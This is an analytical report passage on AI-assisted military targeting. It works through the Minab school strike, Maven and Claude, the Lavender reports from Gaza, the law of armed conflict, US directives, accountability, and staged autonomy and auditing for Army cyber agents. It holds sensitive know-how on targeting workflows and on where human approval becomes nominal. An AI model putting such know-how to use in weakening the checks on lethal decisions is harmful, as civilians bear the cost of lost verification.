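
US doctrine provides a further, optional check called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether commanders ordered target vetting.

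### What Maven did and what people thought it did

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing senior officials, that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Accounts differ on how much of the target list Maven produced. The Decoder states that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest.

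*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who think the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. They say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. No public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school. Most likely, people listed the compound long ago, and Maven helped move it, with its old label, into the plan for the first day.

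Officials told The New York Times that the error probably reflected human failure rather than new technology. They are probably right about the source of the wrong label, but the software may still have affected the people who could have corrected it. According to The New Indian Express, officials familiar with the inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, and Bloomberg found that some personnel expected Maven to spot inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

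Palantir may be right that the check was not its job, but some staff relied on it, and that combination is dangerous. In the automation-bias experiments, people gave too much weight to a machine's answer. Here, staff may have assumed that the machine had run a check nobody had set it to run. The evidence for this is thin, because it is second-hand and does not establish that anyone who handled the Minab record made the assumption. The assumption could plausibly arise, though, because a ten-year-old label can look current on a map that also shows live drone feeds. Printing the date of the last review beside each label would take little effort.

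### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, which sounds too fast for serious review. Defense One concludes that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate its steps. It also quotes Cooper's planners as finding that AI can do hours or days of work in seconds.

But several people can review different targets at once. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, which could be done in a day by about 14 people working continuously or 42 people on eight-hour shifts.

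| Review of each target | Work for 1,000 targets | People on duty at all times to finish in one day | To finish in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 83 | 17 |
| 8 hours | 8,000 hours | 333 | 67 |

The strike rate is also a poor guide to the time available for review, because staff had prepared many of the targets in advance. Albergotti reports that human reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and officials cited by Bloomberg said this left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Even in five days, three people on duty at all times could have given each target 20 minutes. Thousands of people work on US target intelligence, so a staff shortage doesn't explain the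 failure.

The information the reviewers had explains more than the time they had. An analyst comparing a 2013 image with a recent one could have noticed the fence, the second entrance and the playground in less than 86 seconds. With only the old record, the same analyst could have spent 20 minutes and become more confident that the site was a naval facility. Adding reviewers does not help if they all use that record, because their mistakes would not be independent.

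Obtaining new information takes far longer than doing a review. On a generous reading of the reports, the staff who worked on North Korea refreshed 3,000 targets in a year, or about eight a day. At that pace, 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken four months. Some steps also can't be divided among staff. A commander who personally approved 1,000 targets over three 12-hour days would have about two minutes for each.

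Preparing targets years ahead gives analysts time to work carefully, but their results go out of date. Suppose 0.2% of the military buildings on a list are converted to civilian use each year. Out of 1,000 records, about two would be wrong after one year and about 20 after ten. A force that keeps a long target list therefore has to pay to check it every year, even when it doesn't expect to use it.

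### The people whose job was to look for civilians

WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* explains that the Pentagon's teams of civilian-harm specialists helped commanders confirm that targets were military sites, contributed to no-strike lists, and suggested smaller weapons where civilians lived nearby. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and according to Bloomberg's sources, no member of it reviewed the Minab site.

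Before the cut, ten people could have given 1,000 targets 20 minutes each in about 33 hours of work apiece, or roughly four long days. One person would have needed 333 hours, more than eight working weeks, so the cut made a demanding check impossible. These teams would also have been less likely to repeat the other reviewers' mistake, because a civilian-harm adviser starts by asking who is inside a site, while a targeting officer asks whether the site matches its record.

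Nobody can show that the full team would have caught this error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date before the cuts, which stopped the work of updating it. Bryant has an obvious interest in defending the programme, but the staffing figures don't depend on Bryant alone.

The explanations for Minab are largely compatible. Every detailed account includes the outdated record, which was the source of the error. The same record could have led to the same strike without Maven, but the campaign would probably have been slower, with more days in which someone might have looked at a newer image. Time pressure, missing staff and misplaced trust in the software help explain why nobody corrected a mistake that was so easy to find.

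### Would more AI have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. A closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. The Pentagon announced such an effort, using AI agents, in June 2026.

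There is a good case for such a check because its false alarms take little time to review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have a hidden civilian use, and that the software finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 58 targets, eight of them correctly. At 20 minutes each, people could review all 58 in about 19 hours. The two targets it misses are the greater danger, because reviewers may assume that the software has cleared any target it doesn't flag. The software should therefore be able to hold a target back, but its output should never count as a reason to approve one.

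Albergotti's claim is still a little too strong. A human analyst had already noticed the change at Minab, and the targeting platform reportedly carried warnings about old records. Another warning would have helped only if someone had to respond to it. Anyone can edit public maps, so an opponent could mark a "school" on top of a missile depot. A person should therefore examine each flag, but the maps are still worth using because the worst result of a false school label is a delay.

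Central Command has since adopted much of this approach. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more open-source intelligence in targeting and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

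These reforms are sensible and address the actual failure, but they leave the original fault in place. Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases on its own. If it flags a building as a school and the analyst removes that target from today's plan, the building may remain listed as a naval facility in MIDB, where the next planner could rely on the wrong entry. There are good reasons not to let software rewrite such a database unsupervised, but a flag could open a correction that a named analyst has to accept or reject within a week. That would have provided a way to act on the 2019 note.

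### Reports from Gaza and Somalia

Other campaigns have raised similar doubts about human approval. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system, also called Lavender, that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10%.

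On those figures, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people wrongly, and checking all 37,000 would have taken only about 206 hours. The checks were shockingly short, but their content was worse, because confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. An officer could spend an hour on each check and still approve nearly every man the system had wrongly marked.

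The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Neither those directives nor the accounts of six anonymous officers can establish what analysts across the army did under pressure. Records of what analysts opened before each approval, and for how long, could settle the dispute, but outsiders have not seen any.

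The reported failures at Minab and in Gaza differ in where the label came from. People had classified the Minab site years earlier, and software passed that label along. In Gaza, according to the officers, the software itself produced thousands of labels. If so, stale data does not explain the failures there, and updating the records would not be enough to fix them.

Data on whole campaigns could show whether AI makes strikes safer or more dangerous on balance. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, examines US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's object-detection software in December 2017. It reports that civilian harm increased when the software arrived and finds no evidence that AI reduced that harm.

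This is useful evidence against the claim that AI had already made strikes more precise, but it does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that involved Maven is still classified, so outsiders can compare periods but not strikes with and without the software. The US government also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and looser rules could raise civilian harm on their own. The study also covers early detection software, not the platform that the United States used in Iran.

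A single case in Shabibi shows more about human approval. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was a person's decision to treat it as a target, made with very little time and perhaps little information beyond the detection.

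### When approval changes nothing

The Iran campaign formally followed the augmented model, because people approved the targets. But approval has an effect only if something the approver sees or knows could lead to a refusal. At Minab, the decision depended on what the building was, and its label came from a 1980s database. If the reviewers accepted that label without checking it, as the reports suggest, the identification was in practice fully automated, even though it required no AI.

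Approval is nominal when the outcome would have been the same without the approver. A simple way to look for nominal approval is to count refusals. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and that reviewers have an independent even chance of catching each one. The probability that they refuse none is about one in a thousand. If reviewers pass every target on a long list, then either the list was almost perfect or they were unlikely to catch errors. The count should include only refusals based on what the target is, because dropping a target when the aircraft lack fuel doesn't involve checking whether it is a school. The Pentagon has not published how many of the Iranian targets its reviewers removed, or why.

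Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. Summers wants allied governments to redesign that oversight and agree now on which judgements should stay human. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise.

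Dividing the questions in this way is useful, but at Minab both advisers could have given careful answers about a naval facility that no longer existed. Someone first has to establish what the site is now, using a source other than the target record. The approval form could include a line for the officer to record that source and its date, and any target with the line left blank would be sent back.

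## Who answers for the decision, and what do the rules require?

Requiring an officer to record a fresh source for every target comes close to an existing legal duty. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to check what they are about to hit. Its rules come from treaties and from custom, meaning long-standing practice that states accept as law. The most detailed rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding custom.

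### Three duties before an attack

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Under the Protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a school is in military use must presume that it isn't. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

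"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better software can make the duty stricter. If comparing a target with public maps takes an analyst an hour, a force under attack might reasonably skip the comparison. Once the force has software that does it in a second, skipping it is much harder to justify.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, applies these duties to decision support systems in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. It accepts that such systems can help, since commanders must assess information from all available sources. But it holds that people must decide whether a target is lawful, and that relying only on one system's output is unlikely to be enough.

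Full automation makes verification harder when the output is a label somebody may later act on. If software marks a building as a barracks and nobody looks at the image, the planner who receives the label has to make the first human check, and needs the image and its date to do so. Full automation can also help with precautions, for example by holding back every target that public maps list as a school.

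A hybrid system raises a different problem, because its threshold describes accuracy on average, while the duty to verify applies to each building separately. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a well-calibrated 95% chance of being military. About 50 of them are not. If an analyst could have checked a building against a new image in ten minutes, the 95% average is a poor defence for attacking it unchecked. A force can reasonably use a threshold to choose which images an analyst sees first, but not to choose which buildings to attack without a human check.

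In theory, the augmented model fits the law best because a person makes each judgement. The ICRC is concerned that one system may merge many analytical steps into a single recommendation, which the person can only accept or reject. To avoid a "rubber stamp", it wants users to have time to deliberate and to be able to challenge the output and cross-check it against another source. It notes that slowing the pace of operations, sometimes called tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

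Proportionality is difficult to automate under any model. Software might estimate that one bomb would kill 12 civilians and a smaller one would kill three. Whether three deaths are excessive depends on what the attack would achieve, and that can change within an hour if the enemy retreats. A rule that automatically approved strikes with fewer than five expected civilian deaths would fix the acceptable number of deaths before anyone knew the target's military value.

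### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how advanced the technology is.

| Category | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human input | A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks one |
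| Operator-supervised autonomous | The same, but an operator can step in and stop it | A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles |
| Semi-autonomous | It engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |

A specific group can be a particular tank formation, but not every tank of a certain model. Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous only because crews follow procedures that make it likely the chosen target will be the only one in view when the missile's sensor switches on. The same missile could therefore count as autonomous if a crew used it differently. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights in use.

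Designers of all three kinds must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and a 2018 US government paper called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. The requirement does not mean that a person must approve each shot. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them in an extra review before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases, ships and vehicles. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons.

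The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

### Does it cover software that only recommends?

The directive mostly does not apply to AI used in military intelligence. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover an agent that disconnects servers, a surveillance drone, a program that reads foreign news, or even an agent that attacks an enemy's network, though such an attack may do physical damage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software has had little scrutiny because officials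 wrongly presume that it leaves human judgement intact.

The boundary is less clear than that conclusion suggests. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets or bring them to an operator's attention. The definition therefore covers target-recognition software built into an armed drone, but probably not the same program in a headquarters, even if staff pass its results to the same drone. A lawyer could argue that software connected directly to a launcher is part of the weapon system, but that argument is much weaker for a program that produces a report.

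CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes defining "autonomous weapon system" to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the directive's logic and would cover software that commands a group of drones. It would still exclude a system such as Maven as long as an officer approves every target, so it would not close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe.

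According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to issue guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. The guidelines could cover even the software that first labels a building, because planners rely on that label.

The Senate committee's bill would put the human-judgement rule into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, create a store of reports on failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither proposal is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but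 by mid-November the Senate had not taken up its own. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon was speeding up its use of AI. In a January memo, the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a program of record, as CSIS notes. This status gives Maven an established place in the department's plans and budget. It does not make Maven a weapon system, so it does not by itself trigger the directive's senior review.

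In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter in which AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor. That would move people from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The chapter also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

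On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Under the memorandum, commanders at every level remain personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the 2023 directive still seems to be the latest public version.

Written principles also have limited effect if nobody has to apply them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. As KJZZ reports, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were still in early stages, which may partly explain these answers. But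 the principles are in a memo, which the GAO's review director distinguished from a formal instruction. The office that helps staff learn the principles had also filled only three of its ten posts.

### Other governments and international texts

America's allies use different wording for the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes three ways Australia's coalition partners word their policies, all based on the same body of law. The British phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as flexible as the American one. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) cites a critic who calls the British defence ministry's 2024 directive on AI a doctrine of process, not prohibition. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to principles including lawfulness, accountability and traceability, but leaves each country to apply them.

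China's stated position covers very little, although it sounds stricter. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on weapons, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, run without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. Read together, these features would exempt any weapon with an off switch, and they do not cover software that advises a commander.

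The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but no treaty bans them. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life, which restates existing law. REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, produced a *Blueprint for Action* in 2024, which the United States endorsed but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed the declaration.

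The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to civilian customers still has to follow the Act for those sales. A military buyer may therefore benefit from some of the company's testing, though that testing won't show how the model performs on targets.

| Text | What it contributes | Is it binding? |
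|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions | Yes; treaties bind their parties, and custom binds more widely |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement and senior review for weapons | Yes, inside the US Defense Department |
| British defence policy | Human involvement suited to the context | Inside the defence ministry |
| NATO strategy | Shared principles | No, a political commitment |
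| ICRC observations | An interpretation of existing law for decision support | No, though the law they interpret is |
| China's 2022 paper | A proposed ban on a narrow class of weapons | No |
| UN resolution and REAIM texts | General principles for military AI | No |
| EU AI Act | Nothing for exclusively military systems | Yes, but it does not apply to them |

When intelligence software only makes recommendations, the law of armed conflict is the main binding constraint on targeting. It imposes duties on people but does not specify what the software must show them or how much time they must have to review it.

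### Who is to blame when nobody could have known?

Suppose software labels a workers' hostel as a barracks, a planner puts the building on a target list, a commander approves a strike, and 40 people die. The developers never saw an image like this one. The planner received a label with no warning, and the commander relied on a process that had been right hundreds of times.

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that there may be no one who can fairly be blamed for some of the harm a learning machine causes. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do.

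The usual view is that commanders remain responsible. The ICRC holds that individuals and their superiors are responsible for legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. This is persuasive up to a point. A commander who fields a detector with a known error rate accepts a risk on other people's behalf, much like one who sends out poorly trained troops. The commander is answerable for taking that risk even if they could not predict the particular mistake.

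The reply is also strongest for states. A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, and may owe compensation, even if no individual is found guilty. Criminal responsibility is narrower because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts accept recklessness, and courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who honestly relied on a wrong label may have committed no crime. The same could be true of an officer who relied on an out-of-date paper map, so this part of the gap existed before AI.

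AI may widen the gap by removing people who could have noticed the mistake. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a conventional planning group has checks and balances because its members have different expertise, whereas the reasons for an AI's choice are almost impossible to understand. A large staff can make the same mistake, but it has more people who might object and who can later explain what they knew.

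Holding the commander or the last approver responsible is fair only if that person had a real chance to decide otherwise. When the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control, Elish (2019) calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who has 20 seconds to decide and sees only a name and a score is in that position. The ICRC acknowledges in its observations that users may be willing to engage with a complex system's output but unable to do so meaningfully.

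Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI target generation. They would also require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, as well as logs and legal reviews of the software. Naming one person would stop participants from shifting blame to each other. But it could also create a scapegoat, so that person needs access to the evidence for each target, enough time to examine it and the authority to refuse. A superior who sets a pace that makes this impossible should be held accountable for that decision.

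Some important decisions fall to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing tools and procedures, rather than to the developer or the commander. Müller and colleagues draw attention to this role, citing the US officials who discussed a planned attack on Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but a phone had stored the journalist's number under an official's name. At Minab, an analyst's note about the site was reportedly stored in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database. Whoever was responsible for linking the two had more power to prevent that error than an officer looking at the final list.

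The three models offer a practical way to divide responsibility. Under full automation, the people who approved the rule and the evidence for it should answer for its results, since nobody else decides the individual case. In a hybrid system, they should answer for the cases the software settles, and the reviewer should answer for the cases it defers. In an augmented system, the reviewer should answer for the judgement, and the people who designed the work should answer for whether the reviewer was able to make one. This division prevents a force from automating a decision and then blaming whoever clicked "approve". It still leaves some gaps, because a rare failure may surprise people who all did their jobs well.

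### Can the supplier set limits?

Suppliers sometimes write their own restrictions into contracts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, according to NDTV. The company also held that people should make the final decision to use force.

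The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger the systems that depend on them. The company challenged this in two courts. A federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In late September a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026). The two rulings concern separate designations, so the second did not simply overturn the first.

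Suppliers have a serious argument for contractual limits on how the military uses their models. They may know better than their customers where a model fails, and a contract can set limits before the law does. But an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide how a country fights, and a commander can't safely depend on software that a supplier might switch off during an operation. NSPM-11 addresses the risk of a shutdown by barring suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). These terms reduce a supplier's control over how the military uses its model, and therefore its share of responsibility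 for that use, but they don't excuse a supplier that hides a known weakness.

Anthropic's two limits would have done little about the problems with decision support. The military used Claude in the Iran campaign, where officers formally approved the targets, so the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not rule out that use. To address those problems, a contract would have to specify what the approving officer sees, which sources the software must check and what records it keeps.

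## When can a task be given more autonomy, and how is that tested?

Neither the law of armed conflict nor a typical supplier's contract sets an error rate at which people may stop checking a system's work. The force using the system has to choose one and test whether the system meets it. US Army Cyber Command began making such choices in 2026, one task at a time.

### Army Cyber Command's board

The command gives each AI agent the same work role as a person. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent has a job qualification record, trains for its role and goes on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, staff show it the right way and it retrains. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that agents start in a sandbox, an isolated practice environment, and move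 to the Army's live network over time. The command loosens their limits as they improve. A governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised.

Eubank, who heads the command, says all this work has a human in the loop. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that every team of agents checks in with a human team daily and that people check its work. Checking actions after they are taken is an audit, so unless a person also approves each action beforehand, some of the work already fits the fully automated model. The published accounts don't describe which actions wait for approval.

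Even if agents are trained to the human standard, passing an exam is weaker evidence of ability in software than in a person. Someone who can trace one intruder can usually trace a slightly different one, but an agent may pass the test and fail on a small variation. Agents can also share the same flaws. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* (2026) reports that the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" in August. If they all run on the same model, they could all miss the same intruder. Retraining also makes an agent's track record less reliable, because 2,000 good decisions by last month's version are only indirect evidence about this month's.

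Ceder reports Eubank's claim that an agent did six months of an officer's work in two days. Six months has about 125 working days, so this would make the agent roughly 60 times faster. But Ceder doesn't describe the task, give an error rate, or say whether the officer worked on it full time or how long people spent checking the result. If checking took three weeks, the agent and its checkers together were only about seven times faster than the officer. A different Army agent also made a cyber workflow about seven times faster, cutting it from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

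A speed gain, even a well-documented one, would show that autonomy is useful but not that it is safe. To judge safety, the board needs error rates, and the command has not published the rates it requires. Eubank's statement that no agent has "strayed" so far is hard to assess without knowing how many actions the agents took and how many of those actions anyone examined.

### From advice to autonomy in stages

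A unit that wants to move a task from augmented to hybrid, and perhaps later to full automation, should start by defining the task narrowly. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a tool that works out which ground a sniper can see with a chatbot sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy". The chatbot identifies enemy units, drafts plans and sends orders to drones. Nobody can test it on everything a soldier might ask, and soldiers will probably use it in ways nobody has tested.

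A usable scope needs to state the conditions as well as the task, and might be "close alerts about failed logins on office laptops at these three bases". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Accrediting a model, as the US agency for imagery does, helps establish what the software can do, but the unit still has to check that its own conditions match. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, much as they already do for weapons.

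Some tasks should not move past this stage. An earlier report from CSET considers ruling AI out of some areas. Probasco and colleagues want extra scrutiny for software that predicts human behaviour, such as an uprising, because past examples are scarce and no physical law connects the inputs to the outcome. A unit can't collect enough cases with known outcomes to justify giving such software autonomy.

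Next, the unit runs the agent silently on the same cases as the analysts. The agent records what it would have done, but nobody sees its answers until the analysts have recorded theirs. This keeps the analysts' answers independent of the agent's, but the analysts can still be wrong. A third person should therefore examine every disagreement, along with a random sample of agreements, since the agent and the analyst can make the same mistake.

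Exercises can show what breaks when the agent really disconnects a server, which a silent run can't. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes them as a bridge between laboratory trials and operations. Exercises are also a good place for a system to fail. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that an Army corps' first test of the Maven Smart System, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Operators, engineers and evaluators kept working on it together, and by 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting.

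The agent can then settle cases alone, starting with those where the cost rule gives a low expected loss for either kind of error and staff can easily undo the action. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a method for choosing the threshold. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the method selects the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers below a set limit. It tests all the candidate rules together, which reduces the risk that an unsuitable one passes by chance. If a unit tested 20 unsuitable thresholds separately, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

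The software has to let people change the confidence threshold after it is set. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that the Army requires the software for Project Griffin, its pilot for agents that respond to intrusions, to let administrators set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds for different levels of response.

Once the agent is settling cases, auditors need to review a sample of them. A purely random sample finds rare errors slowly. If software dismisses a million events a day and one is a missed attack, auditors who review 1,000 of them a day will find a miss about once in three years. They should sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and keep a smaller random sample of everything else. When they estimate the overall error rate, they have to correct for this uneven sampling.

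If the audits go well, the unit can widen the agent's scope, preferably one change at a time. Adding a new region and a more drastic response together would make it hard to tell which one caused a rise in errors. Events can also create pressure to widen the scope without supporting evidence. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israeli officers used targeting software under extensive oversight before October 2023 and with far less afterwards. Israel's military disputes accounts of how its systems worked, but if the reports are right, oversight fell because policy changed, not because the software did better in tests.

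The unit should also decide in advance when to withdraw autonomy. Suppose the limit is one error in 1,000 cases and auditors check a random 500 settled cases a week. If the system is exactly at the limit, they will find one error every two weeks on average. If the unit withdraws autonomy whenever a week's audit finds three or more errors, it will withdraw it needlessly from such a system about one week in 70. If the error rate jumps to 1%, there is an 88% chance that the unit will withdraw autonomy in the first week.

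A task's autonomy can be withdrawn only if people can take the work back. Probasco and colleagues recommend that any deployment be reversible, but staff cuts can make that difficult. Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had once taken 2,000. If a force cut its staff to that level as soon as automation succeeded, and the software then became unreliable during a campaign, the remaining 20 could not keep up the same pace by hand. Their commander would have to accept fewer targets or keep using software that had failed its audit.

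### How many error-free cases are enough?

A system with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling n independent cases without an error. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. After 3,000 error-free cases, a unit can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

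*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lets software process documents automatically only if the upper limit on its error rate, not just the observed rate, is below what the organisation will tolerate. An intelligence unit could adopt the same rule. The table applies it to missed threats on a network that faces 10 real threats a day.

| Miss rate to rule out | Real threats needed, with no misses | Time at 10 threats a day |
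|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 days |
| 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | More than 8 years |

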